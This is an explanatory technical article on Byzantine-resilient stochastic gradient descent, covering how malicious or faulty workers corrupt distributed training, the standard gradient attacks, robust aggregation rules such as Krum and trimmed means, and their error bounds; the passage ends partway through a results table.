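# Byzantine-resilient stochastic gradient descent: classifying and filtering malicious gradients

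## How does distributed training work, and what can a malicious worker do to it?

Byzantine-resilient stochastic gradient descent is a group of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some may return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Computers called workers do the calculations, and a central computer called the server combines their results and updates the model. The server usually averages the results, but a single bad worker can ruin an average. Since 2017 researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a formula that a minority of extreme values has little effect on. A gradient filter is a classifier that accepts or rejects each worker's contribution before the server updates the model. Like any classifier, a filter makes errors, and the main question is whether its benefits outweigh them.

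### Gradients, workers and the server

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step in the direction opposite to the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent repeats this step many times.

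Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample called a mini-batch. The resulting gradient is correct on average, but each one differs from the true gradient by some random noise. The standard deviation of the noise falls with the square root of the mini-batch size, so a hundred times as many examples cut it by a factor of ten. This noise would be a minor problem if every worker were honest, but a dishonest worker can send a false gradient whose error looks like ordinary noise.

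In the distributed version that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, analysed, training proceeds in rounds. The server sends its current parameters x to n workers. Each honest worker draws a mini-batch from its data, computes a gradient and sends it back. The server then computes

x_new = x − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

where gᵢ is the vector from worker i, γ is the learning rate (the size of the step) and F is the aggregation rule. If a worker sends nothing, the server counts its vector as zero. With honest workers the natural choice for F is the mean: independent errors partly cancel, and the average of n gradients has noise smaller by a factor of √n.

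The workers may be accelerators in one data centre; Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 of them. They may also belong to different owners, as in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or banks train a model together without sharing their raw data. In federated learning, a worker often takes several training steps locally, then sends the total change in its model, called a pseudo-gradient, instead of a single gradient.

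### Byzantine faults

The term "Byzantine" comes from a distributed computing paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors who may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The generals represent computer components, and the traitors represent components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system.

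Computer scientists now call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, rather than only stop working. Research on distributed training uses the word in this sense, but much of the original Byzantine generals problem does not arise there. A worker that reports to one trusted server cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. The workers also do not have to reach a consensus, and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observed in *Fall of Empires* that SGD tolerates some noise. Engineers could still use the classical solution, in which several machines perform the same computation and compare results, but Blanchard and colleagues objected that this defeats the purpose of distributing the work.

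A Byzantine worker need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the same work, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets alongside attackers. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, is another non-malicious cause that has attracted attention as training runs have grown. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of pre-training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

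Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of such faults. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, restoring the correct parameters after every step so that errors could not build up. The faulty gradients were close to the correct ones. On the worst machine, the error never exceeded about 5% of the length of the true gradient. Without the restoring step, the parameters drifted away from those of the healthy machine. Fine-tuning on some of the machines also produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the model.

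A hardware fault can also produce a very large error in a single number. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits during training to study the effects. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, flipping bit j of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, which for j = 4 is a factor of 65,536. Small gradients have more zeros in the exponent, so a flip is more likely to inflate them. Xia and colleagues' protection includes a small filter that measures how much the signal grows across a layer on each worker, compares that growth with the median of the other workers, and flags the largest deviation if it exceeds a threshold.

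Accidents of this kind seldom repeat exactly. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that recomputing the latest training step after a detector flagged it was an effective remedy. This would not work against a malicious worker, which would send the same false gradient again.

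### How one worker controls an average

Averaging offers no protection against such a worker, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten workers, and the nine honest gradients all equal 1. The tenth worker wants the server to obtain some other average, v. It sends 10v − 9, because

(9 + 10v − 9) / 10 = v.

For v = −1, the malicious worker sends −19, and the server takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction. For v = 0, it sends −9, and the parameter does not move.

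Blanchard and colleagues proved the general result. Take any linear combination λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with non-zero weights, and any vector U. The last worker can force the result to equal U by sending

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

With equal weights, this is n times the desired average minus the sum of the honest gradients, the form that appears in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019). The proof also applies if the server gives doubtful workers a smaller weight in the average, because a worker whose weight is divided by ten can send a vector about ten times as large. Blanchard and colleagues noted that only a weight of exactly zero would prevent this, and that the server would then need a way to detect which worker is Byzantine. Gradient filters try to provide that detection.

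The attacker needs to know the honest sum to make the average exactly v, but it can do damage without knowing anything. If the tenth worker sends −1,000,000, the average will be near −100,000 whatever the others computed, though anyone who looks at the ten numbers will notice. To shift the average by some amount, a lone worker must change its message by ten times that amount, so it can shift the average only a little without standing out. More dangerous attacks spread the shift over several workers and keep each message within the range that noise would explain.

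### What a threat model has to fix

Whether a defence works depends on what the malicious workers can do. A threat model is the list of assumptions about their abilities, and papers differ in these assumptions more than their similar vocabulary suggests.

The first entry is usually the number of Byzantine workers, b. Most theory requires b < n/2, because a server that can only compare workers with one another cannot bound the error once half are Byzantine. Proofs for particular rules often require a smaller share of Byzantine workers.

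Blanchard and colleagues assumed that attackers know the aggregation rule and see the current round's honest gradients before choosing their own. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) likewise assumes that faulty machines have complete knowledge of the system. Theorists like this assumption because a guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against weaker ones. Critics object that a real worker sees only its own data and the model, but Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg pointed out in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that if all workers draw data from the same source, an attacker who controls a representative group can use those workers' data to estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients.

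Colluding workers can also defeat a rule that withstands a single attacker. To avoid the weakness of averaging, a server might pick the one gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. Suppose eight honest workers send 1, one attacker sends −17 and its partner sends −1. The first attacker gives up its own chance of being selected to pull the mean of all ten values to −1, its partner's value. The partner's total squared distance to the others is then 8 × 4 + 256 = 288, compared with 4 + 324 = 328 for an honest gradient, so the server selects −1.

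Many analyses assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout training. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) points out that the set of Byzantine workers can change when participants join or leave, hardware fails intermittently, a software update opens or closes a security hole, or an attacker alternates between good and bad behaviour to escape detection. Earlier work had established that training cannot converge in general if the identities change in every round. The paper's method keeps nearly the best known convergence rate as long as the number of rounds with a change grows no faster than √T, where T is the total number of rounds. Any defence that relies on a worker's record is vulnerable to these changes, because the worker may no longer behave as it did when the record was made.

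A further assumption concerns what the attackers corrupt. A Byzantine worker may send any vector. Under data poisoning, a weaker threat, the worker computes its gradient faithfully but on corrupted examples. Label flipping is the simplest case: with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker might replace each label l with 9 − l. Some researchers regard arbitrary gradients as largely fictitious and would prefer to prepare for poisoned data alone. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, examined what the stronger protection costs. For a broad class of loss functions they found the same error floor, the error that remains however long training runs, under both threats. It is of the order of

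(b/n) · (ζ²/μ)

where ζ² bounds the differences between honest workers' gradients and μ describes how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. By this measure, protection against arbitrary gradients costs nothing extra. They also compared ways of spreading the poison. When honest workers hold different kinds of data, a given share of bad examples does more harm if it fills the datasets of a few workers completely than if it takes a small part of everyone's.

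That result concerns the loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examined performance on new data and found a difference between data poisoning and Byzantine workers. It used uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss on any example can change, in the worst case, when one honest training example is replaced. For convex losses and one of the best robust aggregation rules, data poisoning worsens stability by an amount of order b/(n − b). Byzantine workers worsen it by the order of the square root of that fraction, at least when they make up a third or more of the workers but not close to half. The square root is larger because the fraction is below 1. In the proof, Byzantine workers watch the honest messages and can switch to an extreme value as soon as the replaced example makes a difference,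 whereas a poisoner has to commit to a dataset before training starts. For fewer than a third, the matching lower bound is missing, so the gap is unproved in the range where most operators would hope to be.

Nearly all of this literature assumes that the server is trustworthy, although a single server is a single point of failure. Blanchard and colleagues suggested replicating the server with standard techniques. A smaller line of work, including *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), allows servers to be Byzantine too.

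Perhaps the most important assumption for a filter is that honest workers share one data distribution, because their gradients then differ only by noise and a gradient that stands far apart is suspicious. When their data differ, a hospital with unusual patients will send unusual gradients in good faith. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warned in *ByzFL* that robust methods can then discard honest updates as outliers and slow or spoil convergence. Discarding an honest gradient is called a false rejection, and letting a malicious one through is a false acceptance. Without some limit on how much honest workers' data differ, no meaningful guarantee is possible under either kind of threat.

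Attackers also differ in their goals. Most of the work here concerns attackers who try to stop the model from learning. Baruch and colleagues considered that goal rather uninteresting, because the operator will see the accuracy collapse and respond. They also studied backdoors, where the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen.

### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences against a small set of attacks, mostly from 2017 to 2019. We can compare these attacks on a single entry of the gradient, assuming the honest workers' values have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Noise often exceeds the signal like this late in training, when the true gradient has become small.

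The crudest attack is random noise. Each Byzantine worker ignores its data and sends a vector drawn from a normal distribution:

g_mal ~ N(0, σ²_att)

with an attack deviation σ_att as large as it likes. It exploits the unlimited reach of the average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, noted that the honest updates vary less as the model converges, and the injected noise then weighs more heavily against them. With an attack deviation of 200, a typical false entry lies about a hundred honest standard deviations from the mean. A filter has little trouble with that.

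Reversed and scaled gradients, or sign flipping, add a direction. The worker computes its own honest gradient g and sends

g_mal = −λ · g

with λ > 0. It needs no information about the others. If b workers do this, the average is on the whole (n − b − λb)/n times the honest one, so it changes sign once λ exceeds (n − b)/b. Two attackers among ten need λ above 4. With λ = 10 each sends about −10 for the entry in the example, five or six standard deviations from the honest mean, and size alone is enough to give it away.

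By 2019, researchers had proved that several robust aggregation rules keep their output within a bounded distance of the mean of the honest workers' gradients. Two papers from February and March of that year showed how much harm malicious workers can do while the output stays within such a bound.

Xie and colleagues started from the observation that gradient descent depends on direction. A step lowers the loss only if the aggregated vector has a non-negative inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the angle between them is at most 90 degrees. As training converges the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the mini-batch noise stays, so a vector can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. In inner product manipulation every Byzantine worker sends

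g_mal = −ε · ḡ

where ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients. The formula resembles sign flipping. The difference is that the attackers use the honest mean, or an estimate of it, and choose ε to suit the rule they face.

Attackers can defeat the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each entry separately, by sending large values. In a toy example from Xie and colleagues, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is +0.1, but the attackers' values shift the median to the lowest honest value, −0.1. Xie and colleagues proved that, when b of the n workers are Byzantine and b is just short of a majority, the attack succeeds once every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − b − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest gradients. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, this threshold is about 0.29σ, and the gradient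 of a converging model will eventually fall below it.

Attackers can use a small ε to defeat Krum, a rule that keeps only the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. They all send the same short vector, so the distances between their vectors are zero, while noise keeps the honest gradients apart. Krum may then choose the malicious vector, which moves the model a small step uphill. A small ε does less harm when the server takes a plain average. With three attackers among ten workers and ε = 0.1, the step shrinks to 67% of its honest length but still points downhill.

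In the running example, ε = 0.1 gives a malicious entry of −0.1, which is only about half a standard deviation from the honest mean, so the defender cannot identify it by size. A negative value is not a reliable sign of an attack either, because with this much noise about three in ten honest entries are also negative. Detection gets harder as training continues, because the distance between −εḡ and ḡ shrinks with ḡ while the spread of the honest gradients does not.

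Baruch and colleagues aimed directly at that spread. Their attack, "A Little Is Enough", sets each entry j of the malicious vector to

μⱼ + z · σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for that entry. Other versions subtract the deviation. The number z is as large as the attackers can make it without becoming outliers, and Baruch and colleagues derived it by counting. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than theirs. The malicious value then sits in the middle of the sorted list, and a median returns it. Baruch and colleagues looked for the point below which 48/50 = 96% of a normal distribution lies, which gives z = 1.75. Zhang and colleagues state the threshold with the honest workers alone in the denominator: 24/26, or about 92%, and z near 1.43.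 This fits the argument better, since among 26 honest workers one expects about two beyond 1.43 standard deviations and only one beyond 1.75.

The attack is powerful because the model has many parameters. An honest gradient misses the mean by roughly σ in each of its d entries, so its distance from the mean is about σ√d. A malicious vector's distance is zσ√d, so with z = 1 it is no further from the mean than a typical honest gradient. In the running example, one of its entries is 3, or −1 if the attackers subtract, and neither value is unusual. Honest errors mostly cancel when averaged because they point in random directions, but the malicious errors are identical and add up. With 24 attackers and z = 1.75, they shift each entry of a plain average by 24/50 × 1.75σ = 0.84σ, about four times the noise in the average of the 26 honest gradients.

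Zhang and colleagues call this attack omniscient because it uses statistics of the honest updates. Baruch and colleagues presented it as the first attack on distributed learning that did not need omniscience. Both descriptions are defensible, and which one fits better depends on how closely the attackers' own data resemble everyone else's. If the resemblance is close, their estimates of μⱼ and σⱼ are good; otherwise, the estimates may be poor.

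The obvious countermeasure is to reduce the noise that hides the attackers. Byzantine workers can add a bias of order σ√(b/n) in each round without standing out, and larger mini-batches shrink σ. Dorfman and colleagues calculated that, to make the bias small enough over T rounds, each worker needs a mini-batch that grows in proportion to T. Each worker must then compute on the order of T² gradients in total, which is impractical for a long run.

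These attacks are old, and withstanding them is little evidence that a defence would hold up against an attacker who has studied it. They are still used as a baseline, and the ByzFL library of González and colleagues includes sign flipping, inner product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough", together with versions of the last two that search for the most damaging ε or z in every round. Zhang and colleagues describe other successors. One picks the longest malicious step whose distance to every honest gradient stays below the largest distance between two honest gradients. In another, the mimic attack, the Byzantine workers copy the gradient of one honest worker, so that its data count several times over and everyone else's count for less. A filter that examines gradients one at a time cannot detect this, because every gradient it sees is genuine.

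## How do robust aggregation rules withstand a malicious minority?

Robust aggregation rules either ignore extreme gradients or give them less weight the further out they lie. The server does not need to identify the malicious workers, but most rules need an upper limit, b, on their number. Some rules treat each entry of the gradient separately and others compare whole gradients. This choice affects how much computation a rule needs, how many Byzantine workers it tolerates and which attacks succeed against it.

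Five workers training a model with a single parameter can illustrate most of the rules. Four are honest and send gradients of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.025. The fifth sends −50. The mean of all five is −9.18, so a server that averages them would take a large step in the wrong direction.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values for each entry. In the example this is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the fifth worker had sent −1,000,000. As long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median lies between two honest values.

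For each gradient entry, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. With b = 1, it drops −50 and 1.3, and the average of the other three is 0.93. The rule discards an honest value because a malicious one could be at either end. Both rules take little computation. For a model with d parameters, the median takes on the order of nd operations and the trimmed mean nd log n.

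*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gave error bounds for both rules. If each worker holds N examples from the same distribution, training with the trimmed mean ends with an error of order

(b/n)/√N + 1/√(nN)

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain if everyone were honest, and the first is the damage that Byzantine workers can do. No method can improve on this order. The median adds a further term of order 1/N but needs weaker assumptions about the gradients.

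The median can also fail when nobody attacks. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) considered an odd number of workers whose gradients are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many workers take part. They found the same problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after cutting each class to half the size of the one before. Sixteen honest workers each computed gradients on one example at a time. The two most common classes made up 75% of the data, so most gradients came from them, and the model trained with the median learned only those two. Krum and the geometric median, both described below, failed in the same way. The trimmed mean avoided this failure because it averages over more of the values.

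### Krum and the geometric median

Krum compares whole gradients. For each one, the server computes the squared distances to all the others and adds up the n − b − 2 smallest. The gradient with the lowest total becomes the update. In the example each score is a sum of two squared distances:

- 0.7 scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25
- 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10
- 1.1 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
- 1.3 scores 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13
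- −50 scores 50.7² + 51² ≈ 5,171

Krum therefore picks 1.1. Each score leaves out the most distant gradients, so one attacker can no longer send an extreme value to make another attacker's gradient look central.

Blanchard and colleagues required n > 2b + 2. At most b of a gradient's n − b − 2 nearest neighbours can be Byzantine, so this condition ensures that at least one is honest. A malicious gradient can therefore be selected only if it is close to honest ones. Later papers often count the n − b nearest gradients, including the gradient itself. This changes the result in the example, where 1.0 then scores 0.19 and is selected over 1.1, which scores 0.21.

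Krum computes the distance between every pair of gradients, so its running time is of order n²(d + log n). Its update also carries the noise of a single gradient, which loses the main statistical benefit of having many workers. Blanchard and colleagues could guarantee a downhill step, on average, only while the true gradient is long enough compared with that noise. With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, their formula requires the true gradient to be about 4.8 times the typical length of the noise. This condition eventually fails as the model converges, and they proved only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

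Multi-Krum reduces the noise by averaging the m gradients with the lowest scores. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, set m = n − b − 2. In the example, the server then averages 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.05. With m = n − b, it averages all four honest gradients and gets 1.025. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculated that when nobody attacks, Krum may need up to n times as many steps as plain averaging, and Multi-Krum only about n/(n − b) times as many.

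The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Minimizing the total squared distance would give the mean instead. The geometric median may not match any gradient a worker sent. With one parameter, it equals the ordinary median, 1.0 here. With more parameters, it has no simple formula, so the server approximates it step by step, which takes on the order of nd + d/ε² operations for an accuracy of ε.

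### Bulyan and centred clipping

Rules based on distance have a weakness in models with many parameters. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker submits the honest average with one entry changed to a large value. If each entry has noise σ, honest gradients in a model with d parameters lie about σ√d from their average, or 1,000σ when d is one million. An attacker can put an error of this size into a single entry and still be no further from the average than an honest worker.

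Bulyan was designed to resist this attack. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes its two stages. The server first runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2b − 2 gradients. Then, for each entry, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4b − 2 values closest to it. The first stage removes gradients that are far from the others overall, and the second removes extreme entries from those that remain. This reduces the attacker's margin in any one entry by a factor of order √d.

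However, Bulyan needs n ≥ 4b + 3, so it tolerates less than a quarter of workers being Byzantine and cannot run on the five in the example. With one attacker and the minimum of seven workers, it selects three gradients and then keeps one value for each entry. Its computation grows with n², as Krum's does.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, normally the result of the previous round, and limits how far each gradient can pull it:

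v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

The server computes each gradient's difference from the previous result, v, and shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ. It then adds the average difference to v. Suppose v = 1.2 and τ = 0.5. The four honest differences are −0.5, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the server shortens the attacker's −51.2 to −0.5. The average of the five is −0.24, so v moves to 0.96. The attacker contributed −0.1 of that change, and no other gradient it sent could have contributed more than 0.1 in either direction.

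One pass of centred clipping takes on the order of nd operations and is often enough in practice. The proof allows up to 10% of workers to be Byzantine, and its error bound includes a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. They tested larger shares on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 5 or 11 of 25 workers Byzantine, depending on the attack. Centred clipping beat the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum in almost all of these tests.

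### A common measure of robustness

For some years each rule had its own proof under its own assumptions, which made comparison difficult. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common standard, now called (b, κ)-robustness. A rule F meets it if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − b of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − b)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean of the group and the sum runs over its members. The group S stands for the honest workers. The server does not know who they are, so the inequality must hold for every possible group. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest gradients, and a smaller κ is better.

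In the five-worker example the honest spread is 0.047. Dividing each rule's squared error by it gives 0.01 for the median, 0.12 for Krum and 0.18 for the trimmed mean, against about 2,200 for the plain average. But κ describes the worst possible input, and there the order changes. Suppose that among eleven workers five honest ones send −1, five send +1, and one Byzantine worker also sends +1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest spread is 1, so κ is at least 1 for these rules. The same would happen with 1,001 workers and a single attacker. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns 1/9. Allouah and colleagues proved that its κ is at most

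6 · b/(n − 2b) · (1 + b/(n − 2b)),

which shrinks towards zero as the share of Byzantine workers falls.

No rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). To see why, suppose ten workers send eight 0s and two 1s, and b = 2. If the two 1s are malicious, the honest values have zero spread and the rule has to return 0. If two of the 0s are malicious instead, the server receives the same ten numbers, so the rule still returns 0. But the honest values are now six 0s and two 1s, with mean 0.25 and spread 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, which is a third of the spread, and b/(n − 2b) = 2/6 = 1/3.

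For n = 10, the bound is 0.125 with one Byzantine worker, 0.33 with two and 2 with four. It grows without limit as b approaches n/2, where comparing workers with one another no longer works. The guarantee is already much less useful at b = n/3, where the bound reaches 1, because using one honest gradient chosen at random gives the same expected squared error relative to the spread. When more than a third of the workers are Byzantine, no rule can guarantee a smaller error than that on every input.

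Robust rules also introduce error when every worker is honest. A rule designed to tolerate two attackers must still return 0 for the eight 0s and two 1s, although the true average is 0.2. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites the general result that, even without an attack, the squared error can be b/(n − b) times the spread, which is a quarter of the spread in this case.

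Practitioners generally preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it had no proven κ until February 2026. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had shown only that its output points downhill on average under suitable conditions. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved a bound for Multi-Krum and tightened the one for Krum. They defined a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which the inequality holds, and bounded it from above and below. For ten workers and one attacker, their formulas place the coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = n − b, and between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case. Multi-Krum's upper bound stays constant while m is small and then falls as m grows, so keeping as many gradients as possible gives the best guarantee.

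The table lists the smallest proven κ for ten workers and one attacker, where the limit for any rule is 0.125.

| Rule | Result in the example | Order of cost per round | Byzantine workers tolerated | Proven κ (n = 10, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | nd | b < n/2 | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | nd log n | b < n/2 | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | nd + d/ε² | b < n/2 | 5.1 |
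| Krum | 1.1 | n²(d + log n) | b < n/2 − 1 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − b | 1.025 | n²(d + log n) | b < n/2 − 1 | 2.6 |
| Bulyan | needs 7 workers | n²d | b ≤ (n − 3)/4 | – |
| Centred clipping | 0.96 | nd | b ≤ n/10 | 0.29, for a variant |

The values for Krum and Multi-Krum are for the version that counts n − b neighbours. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) describes the variant of centred clipping. This variant has κ = 2b/(n − 3b), so it tolerates Byzantine workers as long as they make up less than a third of all workers.

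A small κ can still allow a large error in a large model, because the spread on the right-hand side of the definition sums the variation across all d entries. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weak assumptions about the noise, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with √d, while the best known estimators avoid this growth. Those estimators search for directions in which the gradients vary suspiciously. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, they require on the order of d² computation per round, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

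### Error floors from noise and heterogeneity

The error in one round matters less than where training ends up. Honest gradients differ for two reasons, mini-batch noise and heterogeneity, the differences between workers' data. Both increase the spread, and a rule's error can increase with it. In April 2026 Ruan and colleagues published a unified analysis that separates the two effects. They measured heterogeneity with two constants, ζ² and B², such that the average squared difference between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest mean is at most

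ζ² + B² · ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f is the gradient of the honest workers' average loss. The ζ² part remains when the model has converged, and the B² part shrinks with the gradient. They found that with any (b, κ)-robust rule, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, falls at a rate of 1/√T towards an error floor of order

(κσ² + κζ²) / (1 − κB²)

where σ² is now the total variance of one worker's mini-batch noise. The bound requires κB² to stay below 1. Very different datasets therefore call for a more accurate rule, and an inaccurate rule can cope only with similar datasets.

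Local momentum removes the noise term. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, each worker sends a running average:

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

With β = 0.9, this average covers roughly the last ten gradients. An honest worker's noise is independent from round to round, so it largely cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues explained that an attacker who hides a small push inside the noise, as in "A Little Is Enough", has to push in the same direction every round to do lasting damage. Averaging does not shrink such a push, so the push becomes easier to see as the honest workers' averages move closer together. The theory requires β to be closer to 1 for longer planned runs, so that the average covers more rounds.

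Differences in data do not cancel in this way. A hospital with unusual patients pulls the model in a similar direction in every round, and a longer average only measures that pull more precisely. With momentum the floor is therefore

κζ² / (1 − κB²).

With momentum, the convergence rate remains 1/√T. For losses that stay steep away from their minimum, with steepness μ, the remaining error falls faster, at a rate of 1/T. The floor in the loss itself is then the same expression divided by μ.

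Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so a better analysis could not lower these floors by more than a constant factor. They constructed a rule whose error in each round is as large as (b, κ)-robustness allows and always pushes the model in the same direction. This shows what κ alone can guarantee, but a particular rule with the same κ may do better because its errors may not consistently push in one direction.

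Other lower bounds apply more widely. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds keeps an error of order (b/n) · σ²/μ. This bound covers all the rules above when they use only the current round's gradients. For heterogeneous data, Gaucher and colleagues cite a result showing that no distributed algorithm can give a useful guarantee once b/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This threshold falls from one half at B² = 0 to one quarter at B² = 2.

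Ruan and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with 17 workers and four rules: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median. Even without attackers, all four did worse than a plain average when the workers held very different data. Momentum made almost no difference in that setting with mini-batches of 64. When the data were similar but each mini-batch held a single example, the rules did much worse than averaging, but adding momentum made them perform about as well. With both problems present and four Byzantine workers, momentum helped against every attack tested, but the rules still did worse than an average over the honest workers alone. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

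### Byzantine error as an inexact gradient

Gaucher and colleagues reached some of the same conclusions in February 2026 by a shorter route. If the heterogeneity bound is substituted into the definition of (b, κ)-robustness, the aggregate g̃ satisfies

‖g̃ − ∇f‖² ≤ κζ² + κB² · ‖∇f‖²

when workers compute full gradients without mini-batch noise. This is the standard description of an inexact gradient, one with a fixed error plus an error proportional to its length. Researchers in optimisation have studied such gradients for years without any attackers in mind, and their theorems now carry over. A known result for gradient descent immediately gives the floor κζ²/(μ(1 − κB²)), which is the best possible up to a constant for rules whose κ is close to the lower limit. The server does not need to know who sent what to achieve it. The workers' identities help only against mini-batch noise.

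The same approach yields faster algorithms. The number of rounds that gradient descent needs grows with the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. Accelerated methods need a number that grows with its square root, so for a condition number of 10,000 the factor falls from 10,000 to 100. But acceleration is more sensitive to errors. Earlier analyses of accelerated methods with proportional error required κB² to be at most about 1/10,000 at this condition number, and Gaucher and colleagues relaxed this to about 1/100. If the data are as heterogeneous as the theory allows, the accelerated method tolerates only about one Byzantine worker in a million even under the relaxed condition, compared with one in 10,000 for ordinary gradient descent. The results also assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere,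 unlike the loss of a neural network.

### Mixing gradients before aggregation

If a rule's error depends on the spread of the honest gradients, the server can try to reduce that spread first, a step called pre-aggregation. In bucketing, the server divides the gradients into small random groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages of honest gradients lie closer together than single honest gradients, but one malicious gradient spoils its whole group. If 17 workers form eight pairs and one single, four attackers can spoil four of the nine groups, almost half.

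Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its n − b nearest neighbours, itself included. In the five-worker example, the four nearest neighbours of every honest gradient are the four honest gradients, so all four become 1.025. The attacker's −50 becomes −11.8, the average of −50, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.025.

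Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1).

For the median with one attacker among 100 workers, mixing lowers the proven value from 4.1 to 0.41. With one attacker among ten, it raises the value slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, so the formula shows an improvement only when Byzantine workers are a small minority. Mixing takes on the order of n²d operations, about the same as Krum.

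In experiments, mixing helped even where the formula guaranteed little. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. They tested each rule against five attacks, using local momentum throughout. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the most damaging attack. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
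|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

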